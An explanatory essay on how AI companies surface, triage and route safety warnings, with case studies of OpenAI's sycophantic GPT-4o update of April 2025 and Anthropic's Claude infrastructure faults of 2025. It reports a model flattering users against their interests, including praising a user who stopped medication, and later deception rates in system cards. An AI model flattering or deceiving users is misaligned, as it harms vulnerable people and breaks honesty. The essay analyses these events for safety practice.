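# Feedback loops in AI product safety: how warnings are surfaced, triaged and routed to people who can act

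## The three parts of a safety feedback loop

A safety feedback loop is the path by which a sign of harm from an AI product reaches someone with the power to change the product or protect the people affected. In a complete loop, someone also checks afterwards whether the decision worked. Aviation and medicine have had such reporting systems for decades. Companies that sell chatbots need them because nobody can test a general-purpose product in advance against everything people will do with it. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because the model flattered users. In its account of the episode, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company admitted that its tests will not catch everything and that real-world use helps it spot subtler problems.

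The loop has three parts. Surfacing means making a sign of harm visible to the organisation, as when a user fills in a form or an automated detector flags a conversation. Triage means judging which signs are real, how serious they are, which belong together and which to handle first. Routing means delivering a triaged issue to a person or body able to decide on it. The process can be divided in other ways. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) use a similar scheme of individual reports, aggregation and action in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*.

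### Where the signs come from

Rating buttons take one click, so they can collect a great many signals. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, according to OpenAI, but the click alone does not show what. Because the buttons record whether the user liked an answer, they are poor at detecting harms that feel pleasant at the time. A user has little reason to press thumbs-down when a chatbot has just confirmed their false belief, and OpenAI concluded that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses.

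A report form lets users explain what went wrong. Under the State of Oregon's *User Feedback* (2026), a policy for AI systems that the state builds or configures, a thumbs-down should open a short form with a category (wrong, incomplete, unsafe, unclear or other), a free-text box, room for screenshots and an optional email address for follow-up questions. Forms work for harms that users recognise and think worth describing, but they miss people who do not know that anything is wrong or have given up on the product.

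In a support message, a customer or worried relative may describe weeks of conversations, while a form would capture only one bad reply. But support staff who mostly handle billing and login problems tend to treat a message as finished once they have answered it, even though the answer may not lead to any change in the product.

Classifiers, automated detectors that score messages or conversations for a given kind of content, have the advantage of not depending on complaints. At a June 2024 workshop held by the US National Academies and recorded in their *Safety in Context* (2025), David Bates of Harvard University said that parts of medicine still rely on spontaneous reporting and reduce harm less than desired. He hoped that automated detection would reveal problems that now go unacknowledged. But a classifier detects what its designers built it to detect, so it can miss a new kind of harm,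 or one that builds up over months in messages that look harmless one at a time. When the harm is rare, its false alarms may also outnumber its correct detections.

Before release, expert testers can notice a change in a model's manner that no metric covers. But there are few of them, and they work for a limited time under artificial conditions. An afternoon of testing will not show how a model affects a lonely person who talks to it every night for six months. Testers also tend to report impressions, which are hard to weigh against quantitative data.

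Staff know things that no outsider can see, such as which tests a team skipped or which complaints it set aside, but they may not speak up. Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School told the National Academies workshop that oppressive hierarchies and the fear of seeming incompetent or negative keep people quiet. Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, added that rewarding workers for being accident-free can teach them not to report accidents. AI companies probably have similar problems, but both experts were describing other workplaces, and nobody at the workshop measured how often staff at AI companies hold back.

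Outside researchers are independent and often more patient than the company. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes a proposal by Shayne Longpre and other scholars for a standard flaw report modelled on disclosure in software security. The standard report would make flaws easier to reproduce and rank. The scholars point out that many flaws come to light only once millions of people are using a model. Researchers generally lack the company's logs, so they can show that a flaw exists but usually not how many users it has affected.

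The press and social media draw attention to problems fastest, but they also leave out the most. Dai and colleagues argue that ChatGPT's flattery spread online because it seemed to affect everyone and made for funny or alarming screenshots, while many serious flaws affect a small group of users in ways that can't be made into a popular post. News stories are about individuals, so they are weaker evidence of a pattern in the system. Public databases of AI incidents have the same limitation because their entries are typically news events. Dai and colleagues think these databases are useful for little more than rough counts by type and severity.

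Most of these channels, including forms, buttons and support messages, work only if a person notices the harm and objects to it. When the user is content, only classifiers, testers and sometimes colleagues or relatives can flag the problem.

### Training data or warning

A company can use the same thumbs-up or thumbs-down click to train a model or treat it as a warning. In the training method OpenAI describes, the model writes answers to a prompt, several "reward signals" rate each answer, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Data from these clicks can supply one of those signals. If the company treats the click as a warning, a person looks at what happened and asks whether the product is hurting someone.

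Training a model on user feedback changes the model slightly without any employee learning that there was a problem. A company can therefore truthfully say that it uses feedback from its users and still have no working safety loop. Using feedback for training can even conflict with using it to warn people. OpenAI added user ratings to the training of its April 2025 update, which, by its own early assessment, helped weaken the signal that had been holding flattery in check.

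### Sorting reports one by one or together

Triage involves ranking reports and deciding which ones describe the same thing, a step people underrate. Dai and colleagues compare two American public systems that handle this step differently. In one, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a regulator, passes each complaint to the bank or lender concerned, which must respond, so people get replies. But Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that grew out of the complaint database, even though academics who analysed the complaints together found troubling trends.

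In the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, by contrast, no single report of a side effect is conclusive. Staff look for side effects reported unusually often after a particular vaccine, and they have discovered many that way. Even this system can be slow to show who is at risk. Doctors first noticed heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination through individual cases, and only a later analysis of the reports showed that the raised risk appeared to be confined to younger men. Dai and colleagues think that breaking the reports down by age and sex from the start would have confirmed this sooner.

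An AI company can end up handling complaints one by one without deciding to. If support agents resolve each ticket separately, nobody may learn that several hundred tickets are about the same fault.

### Who has authority to act

Authority to act is the power to block a launch, withdraw or change a model, contact a user or notify an outside body. One person rarely holds all of these powers, so who should receive a warning depends on the action needed.

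Whoever approves releases can block a launch, and the release rules determine which evidence counts. According to OpenAI, the safety evaluations that could block a launch in spring 2025 dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The company also evaluated hallucination and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to block launches. An evaluator who found a worrying deception score could therefore report it but usually could not block the launch. OpenAI has since committed to treating such behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch.

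Some fixes to a model already in use take longer than others. Engineers can almost immediately edit the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. Restoring an earlier model took OpenAI about 24 hours in April 2025. Changing the training is slower still, because the team must produce and evaluate a new version while users keep talking to the old one.

Contacting a user or notifying the police is a different power from changing the product, because it acts on a person. The engineer who can restore an old model does not normally decide whether to look up a customer and call the police. Whoever makes that decision has to weigh the customer's privacy against the danger, under a rule that sets how much evidence is enough. A rollback also does little for a user who is already in crisis, so a single alarming conversation may need to reach both the people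 who run the model and the people who can contact the user.

At the National Academies workshop, Missy Cummings of George Mason University gave an example of oversight without the authority to act, in which people could oversee autonomous vehicles but could not intervene to prevent a crash. She proposed a chief AI officer in every organisation whose AI could cause harm. A title alone may not give someone enough authority. Melissa Valentine of Stanford University described data scientists who worked closely with users but ranked low in their team and had to compromise on practices they thought important.

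European rules come closer to spelling out these powers. Companies that sign the EU's general-purpose AI *Code of Practice* (2025) commit to defining who is responsible for serious risks at every level of the organisation and giving those people adequate resources. If a signatory cannot judge a model's risks acceptable, it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model, or keep it off the market, as necessary. Signatories also commit to reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. However, the code's safety chapter applies only to what the European Commission calls the "small number of providers of the most advanced models", so most companies that sell AI products fall outside it.

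Dai and colleagues note that a company that collects reports about its own system knows the most about it and can change it, but may choose to ignore what it finds. Outsiders who collect reports, such as charities and government agencies, usually cannot change the system themselves and have to work through publicity or the law.

### Why one broken part is enough

Some invented figures show how the parts combine. Suppose that an AI product causes 1,000 separate harms in a year. The company surfaces 20% of them, which is 200. Its staff triage half of those correctly, leaving 100, and half of the 100 reach someone who can act. If that person always acts, the company has acted on 50 harms, or 5%:

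0.20 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.05

Each figure is a conditional probability. The second is the chance of correct triage given that the harm has surfaced, and the third is the chance of reaching a decision-maker given that the harm has surfaced and been triaged correctly. The overall chance of success is therefore the product of the three, so middling performance at every stage produces poor performance overall.

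Doubling any one of the three rates would double the result if the other two stayed the same, but they may not. For example, if the triage staff can judge only 100 cases correctly in a year, doubling collection from 200 cases to 400 cuts their success rate from a half to a quarter, and still only 50 cases reach a decision-maker. If the routing rate is zero, the company could surface all 1,000 harms and act on none of them.

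The average also hides a difference between common and rare faults. Suppose 100 people encounter the same fault and each of their reports has an independent 5% chance of getting through. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or more than 99%. For a fault that affects five people, it is about 23%, and for one that affects a single person, it is 5%. A loop that loses most reports can therefore still catch most widespread faults and make its owners think it works. The assumption of independence is optimistic, because if no route to a decision-maker exists, all 100 reports fail.

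### Warnings that never arrive and warnings that lose

The central failure of these loops is that an organisation collects feedback but no decision-maker receives the warning it contains. In the arithmetic above, this is a routing rate at or near zero. People inside the organisation can easily miss the failure, because they may still be counting and charting the feedback every month.

A separate kind of failure occurs when a decision-maker receives a warning and decides not to act on it. OpenAI's April 2025 update is one such case. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it because of favourable user ratings. The three rates in the example do not cover this case. It needs a fourth rate, the chance that someone who receives a warning acts on it, which the example set at 100%.

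Warnings that never arrived and warnings that were overruled need largely different remedies. If a warning never arrived, the company needs a named recipient and a way to confirm receipt. If it was overruled, better delivery won't help, and the company needs to examine the decision: what the decision-maker knew, how much weight the rules gave to that kind of evidence, and who stood to gain from going ahead. Some warnings were rightly overruled, since a company that acted on every alarm would release almost nothing.

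Real cases may not fit clearly into either category. A reviewer may read a report and close it because it falls below the threshold for the next step. If the reviewer had the power to act, closing it was a decision. If the reviewer could only escalate or close it, the people with that power never heard of it, and the fault lies in triage or in the threshold. A warning can also be summarised so heavily on its way to the top that its recipient could not have understood it. Outsiders will struggle to tell these cases apart unless the organisation records who received what and why they decided as they did.

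### What the NIST framework asks for

The best-known American guidance on the subject is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and includes provisions on feedback in all four.

Govern 5.1, the most direct, calls for policies to "collect, consider, prioritize, and integrate" feedback from people outside the team that built or deployed the system. Govern 5.2 adds that the team should regularly build "adjudicated" feedback (feedback someone has already judged) into the design. Under Measure 3.3, users and affected communities should have a way to report problems and appeal outcomes, and the organisation should incorporate their reports into its evaluation metrics. Manage 4.1 calls for a post-release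 monitoring plan that captures and evaluates users' input. Manage 4.3 calls for telling affected communities about incidents and errors and following a process for responding to them.

Separate provisions cover authority. NIST calls for documented roles and lines of communication (Govern 2.1), executives who take responsibility for decisions about risk (Govern 2.3) and assigned responsibility for switching off a system that misbehaves (Manage 2.4). The provisions include every part of a loop but leave the organisation to connect them. None specifies how serious a complaint must be before it goes to the person who can switch the system off, or how quickly it must get there. The provisions also don't cover calling the police about a user.

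On the *Govern* page of its companion playbook, NIST warns that unclear chains of command limit the effectiveness of risk management and that public consultation can become perfunctory. It recommends protection for whistleblowers. The page also describes the usual way of ranking risks, which is to multiply impact by likelihood. NIST lists outside reports among the evidence for estimating likelihood, so a harm that nobody reports can look improbable and be ranked low. Elsewhere in the playbook, NIST suggests tracking the time to respond and the time to repair, which would at least show whether reports lead to action.

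Organisations may choose among NIST's provisions rather than treat them as a checklist, and a revised version is in progress. Oregon's policy, for example, cites four of them, including Govern 5.1 and 5.2, and makes the product owner or a delegate responsible for reviewing and triaging feedback, with a process for rating severity. Before continuing to use a system, the owner should be able to promise that a person will look at any error a user flags and that a recurring problem will lead to a change. Where the risk is higher, Oregon also requires a way for users to escalate a problem to a person, though in June 2026 it was still drafting further rules for those cases.

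## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: testers' doubts against user ratings

In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, despite doubts from some of its own testers. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of the truth or their interests. OpenAI explained the problem briefly on 29 April in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and much more fully on 2 May. Hill and Valentino-DeVries's *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation published in November, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously.

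OpenAI and the Times reporters agree on the general course of events, but differ on whether anyone had identified the problem before the launch and whether the rollback solved it.

### The emails of March 2025

The first sign came in March, weeks before the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who were having extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT. These people wrote that the chatbot understood them better than any person and was explaining the secrets of the universe. Altman passed the emails to some deputies to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the reporters that this "got it on our radar".

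The people who sent these emails seem to have been impressed, so a support agent who received the same messages would have had no fault to fix. The warning got through because people wrote to the top of the company and someone there found the messages strange. This informal route worked, but it depends on luck, and the company cannot tell from an inbox how many people are having the same experience without writing in.

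OpenAI had few other ways to learn of the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that its investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and that the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The reporters mention no change that OpenAI made to the product because of the emails. Altman's deputies may have done more than the reporters learned, but OpenAI's review of the April update a month later still included no test for this behaviour.

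### How OpenAI reviewed the update

Engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes and kept the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, in which some users get a new version and the company compares their behaviour and ratings with those of other users. The version that did best was called HH. The table combines OpenAI's description of its checks with what Hill and Valentino-DeVries learned about HH.

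| Check | What it covered | Result for HH | Could it block a launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed test sets for maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | OpenAI names no such power |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best candidates | Yes |
| Expert "vibe checks" | Whether the model's behaviour felt right to experienced staff | Slightly "off" | OpenAI names no such power |
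| A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences, usage patterns | Users preferred it and came back more often | OpenAI names no such power, but the result decided the launch |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged it. The company was also researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but that research was not yet part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, so testing for it was feasible.

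OpenAI describes the A/B test as the last step, after the safety checks, but in the Times's account the vibe check came after the A/B test. That order would have made the testers' position harder, because they would have been asking colleagues to give up HH when it was already the favourite.

### How the ratings changed the training

In training, reward signals score a model's answers on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and each signal has a weight. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

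Some invented numbers show how a signal can lose influence without anyone touching it. Suppose a user describes a poor business plan, and the model can answer candidly or with flattery. The primary signal scores the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. The click signal scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If the clicks have weight *w* and the primary signal has the remaining 1 − *w*, the totals are:

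candid: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w* = 0.8 − 0.4*w*

flattering: 0.5(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.5 + 0.4*w*

The flattering answer scores higher once *w* is above 0.375. The candid answer's lead on the primary signal is unchanged, but the flattering answer's lead in clicks now outweighs it.

In the same example, testing changes one at a time can mislead. At *w* = 0.2, the candid answer scores 0.72 and the flattering one 0.58. An equal second change in the same direction would raise *w* to 0.4, and the flattering answer would then score higher, by 0.66 to 0.64. Something like this may have happened in April. The update combined changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data, and OpenAI wrote that each had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI has not published the real weights, and real reward signals may not combine by simple addition.

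OpenAI called the diagnosis an early assessment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries put it more firmly, reporting that teams examined HH and found that the training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. But there may have been another cause. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, cites a post by Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, who said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the training and how much from the system message.

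It is also unclear how new the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was. The software developer Simon Willison was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using them to shape the model for the first time, after collecting them for years. But in its first post, OpenAI described such feedback as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models. The extra signal, or its weight, was probably new.

Whatever the exact cause of the change, OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' clicks and then used clicks as part of the evidence that the model was good. A model trained to win approval should do well in a test of approval, so the good A/B result was much weaker evidence than it looked. The vibe checks were the only part of the review that detected the change and did not depend on pleasing the user.

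### What the testers noticed

A member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had said HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. The team had helped make ChatGPT warmer over the years, so its criticism was hard to attribute to a dislike of friendly chatbots. According to three employees, the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

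In OpenAI's milder account, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off and some were more concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing.

The two versions are compatible if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack and then passed on only a general unease about tone. In that case, the people who decided didn't receive the most useful word in the warning, "sycophancy". If they knew what was in the channel, they overruled a fairly specific warning, and OpenAI's account makes it sound vaguer than it was. Neither source establishes which happened or who approved the launch. Georgetown Law lists the question of who approved it among its open questions, along with the performance threshold for release.

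The sources agree that OpenAI launched HH because the users who tried it had responded well, and that the company later called this "the wrong call". Hill and Valentino-DeVries add a commercial consideration. Four employees told them that users in the A/B test were more likely to return to HH daily, and by April the rate of return had become an important measure for the product team.

OpenAI had some reason to be wary of that measure. In autumn 2024 its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since people who are already struggling may turn to a chatbot more. But the finding means a rise in daily visits isn't good evidence that a model is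 serving its users well.

### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. Altman wrote on X that the update "improved both intelligence and personality". Users complained right away that ChatGPT was praising them excessively. Hill and Valentino-DeVries recount that ChatGPT told one user, who was joking, that a café serving soggy cereal had potential as a business. In a more serious example cited by Georgetown Law, a user reported that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT answered that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

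Staff monitored usage and feedback over the weekend. By Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night they changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday 28 April they started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. That day, the ChatGPT teams also gathered in an improvised war room in San Francisco to work out what had gone wrong.

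The first fix came about two days after the full release. That was quick for a fault that OpenAI had not caught in its own trial, and it helped that the flattery was blatant, staff were already watching, and an earlier version was available to restore. Even so, many people were exposed in those two days, since 500 million were using the product each week, according to OpenAI.

In its first public explanation, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and did not mention the testers. It promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction instead. That might not help much, because someone whose delusion a chatbot keeps confirming could stay satisfied for months. OpenAI disclosed the testers' doubts in its second account, on 2 May, which Willison compared to a good engineering postmortem after an outage.

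OpenAI also conceded that it had not announced the update proactively, because it expected the change to be subtle. Georgetown Law asks how OpenAI informed users, after the rollback, that the answers they had received raised safety concerns. The rollback itself would do little for someone who had already acted on such an answer, for example by stopping medication.

### The restored version

OpenAI restored a version from late March, called GG internally, and publicly described it as having "more balanced behavior". Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that GG was sycophantic too. They rely on a post in which Altman called the chatbot "too sycophant-y and annoying" and blamed more than one recent update, which they take to mean GG as well as HH. They report that OpenAI did not want to restore an earlier version because GG had improved at maths, science and coding.

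Figures that OpenAI published later support the remark on social media, which is thin evidence by itself. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a public summary of safety tests, reports a sycophancy score of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 chat model, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common with GPT-5 among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI also said it had adjusted the system prompt of the GPT-4o that stayed in service, and acknowledged that such changes have less effect than further training. The figures suggest that much of the problem remained after the rollback, but they can't show how much the rollback removed, because the card has no score for HH and the model tested in August may not have been identical to GG.

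GG caused no public outcry like the one over HH, probably because its flattery was less absurd. The reporters write that some people used ChatGPT for many hours a day through the spring and summer. They found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot, of whom nine were hospitalised and three died. These numbers do not measure the harm GG did, because the reporters do not match each case to a model version and at least one of the deaths followed conversations that began before HH existed. But the cases involve the kind of user who had emailed Altman in March, and the rollback returned such users to GG, which was released that same month.

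OpenAI's response to HH was therefore fast but incomplete. The rollback dealt with what people were complaining about, but OpenAI needed to measure GG to find out whether it had also dealt with the sycophancy, and it was still working on the test.

### How much weight a vague doubt deserves

In hindsight, OpenAI should have listened to its testers, and the company agrees that the qualitative assessments "were hinting at something important". But nobody outside OpenAI knows how many earlier updates had felt slightly off to someone and turned out fine. By May 2025 the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, each chosen from a pool of candidates, and professional testers will probably find something odd in most candidates.

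Another invented example shows how blocking every update that testers doubt would hold back many sound models. Suppose that 5% of candidate updates have a serious behavioural fault, and that testers express unease about 80% of the faulty ones and 30% of the sound ones. They would flag 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.30 = 32.5% of all updates, and only 0.04 ÷ 0.325, or about 12%, of the flagged updates would be faulty. A company that blocked every flagged update would stop about a third of its launches, and about seven in eight of the blocked models would be sound. Some of those would be safer or more accurate than the models they were meant to replace.

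So a vague doubt can be a good reason to delay an update even though it is a weak reason to cancel one. OpenAI presented its choice as whether to withhold the update because of subjective flags alone, but it could also have paused the launch and tried to measure the problem the testers suspected. If their complaint was that HH validated people too much, testing it on a few hundred prompts from users with bad ideas or false beliefs would have been a reasonable start. In the example above, such a check would clear most of the sound updates after a delay, and the company would only need to cancel those that failed.

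This argument is stronger if the Times's sources are right about the Slack channel. An evaluator can hardly test for "slightly off", but tests for "sycophantic" behaviour already existed. If testers have to describe what the model did, give an example and guess who might be hurt, their reports are more useful to the person deciding and harder to overrule without giving a reason. Some real problems will still be hard to describe at first, so testers should be able to delay a launch on their judgement, before they have data.

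### Whether OpenAI has kept its promise

On 2 May, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve model behaviour for each launch, give more weight to hands-on testing and add sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also promised that proxy measurements or testers' impressions could stop a launch even if the A/B test had gone well. Georgetown Law reviewed the follow-up in July 2025 and found that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged an independent check of them.

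The promise to measure sycophancy is the easiest to verify, and OpenAI acted on it within months. For GPT-5, released that August, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy before launch and measured it during A/B tests, where flattery could now count against a model. It also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. *GPT-5s Are Alive* (2025), a critical review of the release, objects that training against visible flattery may produce flattery that people don't notice, but accepts that making it less extreme is a large improvement in the short run. Training on the score somewhat resembles the April mistake, because a score used to train a model becomes a less reliable test of it. OpenAI's measurements on live traffic are a partial safeguard.

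By November 2025 OpenAI had added mental health and emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT, to its standard tests before release. That month it launched GPT-5.1 Instant, a more conversational model, although the model did slightly worse on emotional reliance than the October version it replaced. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) that early measurements on live users also pointed to a decline, but with low statistical confidence. It explained that bad responses of this kind are too rare for a small A/B test to measure precisely. The model still did better than the August version.

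The launch probably didn't break the commitment, since a company that refused to launch after any slight decline would launch almost nothing. But it went ahead after a proxy measurement had pointed to a problem, so the commitment evidently leaves room for judgement. Commercial pressure also remained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT had told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, in a message linked to a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

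OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) provides similar evidence. It reports that the model showed some kinds of deceptive behaviour more often than its predecessor and others less often. OpenAI suspected that the increase in fabricated facts was partly an error in its own measurement, and said it would investigate. The company had promised to treat deception, among other behaviours, as grounds for blocking a launch.

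In May, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant. Its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that a decline in the model's performance on emotional reliance was not statistically significant, and that a review during online trials found no increase in undesirable responses. OpenAI said it would keep investigating why its offline and online results differed. The model did significantly worse than its predecessor on gore and sexual content, and the company added a safeguard outside the model for sexual content. The card's safety and behaviour results include no sycophancy score, so readers can't use it to check whether the sycophancy of April 2025 has returned.

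OpenAI measures more than it did, and its A/B tests now look for harm as well as approval. But these cards don't show what the hands-on testers thought or whether they objected. Zvi Mowshowitz complains more generally in *GPT-5.6* (2026) that OpenAI's cards leave out a lot of what Anthropic includes in its own. These documents describe no launch that OpenAI stopped because its testers felt uneasy. That is weak evidence against the company, because a blocked version would normally never get a card. Outsiders could judge whether OpenAI keeps its promise if each card listed the testers' objections and explained how OpenAI had resolved them.

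## Claude's faults of August and September 2025: complaints without a clear cause

In August and September 2025, three separate technical faults made Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, give some users worse answers. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published by Anthropic on 17 September 2025, describes the company's triage in unusual detail. This was a failure of quality rather than a safety incident, but a company has to investigate in the same way when users report something dangerous.

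GPT-4o's flattery had been so blatant that users identified it themselves within hours. Claude's users could tell something was wrong, but their descriptions didn't match.

### The three faults

The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's systems started sending some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. Engineers had set up those servers for an upcoming feature that would let the model take in very long documents. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, which spreads traffic across servers, unintentionally sent many more short requests to those servers.

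The second fault was a misconfiguration of servers that run on TPUs, Google's AI chips. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It gives each candidate a probability, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. The misconfigured servers occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context. Someone who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and a programmer might get code with an obvious syntax error.

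The third fault appeared when engineers fixed an older one. In December 2024 they noticed that the TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token, and wrote a workaround. They later traced the problem to parts of the calculation that ran at different numerical precision and so gave different results for which token was most probable. In late August they deployed a proper fix and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug that sometimes made a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens return completely wrong results.

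| Fault | Models | Dates | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and took until 16 September to extend it to all its own products | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour (31 August); about 30% of Claude Code users at least once |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25–28 August for the Opus models, 25 August–2 September for Sonnet 4 | Anthropic gives no figure |
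| Faulty token shortcut | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | From 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates) to 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 | Anthropic gives no figure |

Claude Code, in the first row, is Anthropic's tool for programmers. People who used Claude through another company's cloud service were mostly unaffected. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, and the other two faults affected neither service. Two people using the same model could therefore have had quite different experiences. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that outside developers pointed out how hard it is to run one service on three kinds of hardware.

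### Why the complaints did not point to a cause

Users began reporting worse answers in early August, but Anthropic found these reports hard to distinguish from the normal variation in feedback. Some scepticism was reasonable, since complaints that a model has got worse often turn out to be unfounded, as Willison pointed out in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, once the reports had become more frequent and persistent.

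A hypothetical example shows why the early complaints were easy to miss. Suppose users make a million requests a day and complain about 0.1% of sound answers and 1% of faulty ones. On a normal day, they send 1,000 complaints. If a fault affects 0.8% of answers, they send 1,072, of which 80 are about the fault. If the daily total normally swings by 10%, nobody would notice the increase. If the fault affects 16% of answers, the total rises to 2,440. Everyone would notice that, but they couldn't tell from the total what had gone wrong.

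Grouping the complaints would help more than counting them. In the example, users complain ten times as often about answers from the faulty servers, starting on the first day, but staff can only see the difference if they know which server produced each answer. Anthropic knew that complaints were increasing online but had no clear way to connect them to its recent changes. Vaccine-safety staff similarly need to break reports down by age and sex. An AI company would need to break complaints down by at least model, server, platform and software version. With so many groups, some will look bad by chance, so engineers would still have to test any suspected cause.

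The routing also made users' accounts contradict each other. Anthropic calls it "sticky", because once the wrong server had answered a user, the same server was likely to answer the follow-up messages. Suppose that 1,000 users make 100 requests each and 0.8% of the requests go wrong. If the errors fall at random, about 550 users get at least one bad answer, most of them only one or two. If the routing is perfectly sticky, eight users get only bad answers and the other 992 see no problem. The actual routing fell between these two cases, so some people found Claude unusable while others, on the same day, could truthfully report that it was working fine.

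The timing misled the engineers. When negative reports spiked on 29 August, Anthropic had made two deployments in the previous four days and changed the load balancing that same day. It did not immediately suspect the load balancing change, which was standard. That change had only magnified a mistake that was already 24 days old.

Anthropic also fixed the problem in stages. In its first notice, which Willison quotes, it blamed a software rollout for 56.5 hours of degraded answers from Opus 4.1 and said it had reversed the rollout for that model. The dates match the second fault, which kept corrupting Sonnet 4's output until 2 September. On 9 September, Anthropic announced in *Model output quality* (2025) that it had resolved two more issues but was still investigating complaints about Opus 4.1. Three days later, after engineers noticed user reports that fitted one of these two bugs, it found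 that the bug had also affected Opus 3. Each partial fix probably reduced the number of complaints, which would have made those that remained look more like the usual level of complaints.

### Why the tests missed it

Before a release, Anthropic runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers make spot checks, and tries the change on a small group. These checks missed the problems users were describing, partly because, according to Anthropic, Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. If Claude puts a stray character in a program, sees the error message and corrects it, a test that checks only the finished program will record a success, even though the user saw the mistake.

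Anthropic also admitted relying too much on noisy evaluations. On a 500-task test on which a model normally scores 80%, chance alone moves the score by about 1.8 percentage points in a typical run. A fault that ruined 0.8% of the answers would lower the score by about 0.6 points, which is well within the noise.

The third fault was hard to reproduce, even for engineers who knew what they were looking for. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug behaved differently when engineers switched on debugging tools. A user could have reported the exact prompt that failed and been told that it worked. Engineers never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, but they reversed the change there as a precaution.

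### The privacy limit

Anthropic restricts how and when engineers can look at users' conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. It says these limits prevented engineers from examining the bad answers they needed to identify or reproduce the faults. When someone complained on social media without including the conversation, engineers had very little to investigate.

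The restriction protects users from a real privacy risk. They tell chatbots about their health and paste in their employers' code, and most of the people whose conversations an engineer might read while looking for a bug would not have complained. Anthropic's help page *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* describes similar protections for people who let the company use their chats to improve Claude. Anthropic removes the link to the user's identity before any review and gives access only to a small number of staff. These protections make the data safer, but presumably also make it harder to match a conversation to the person who complained about it.

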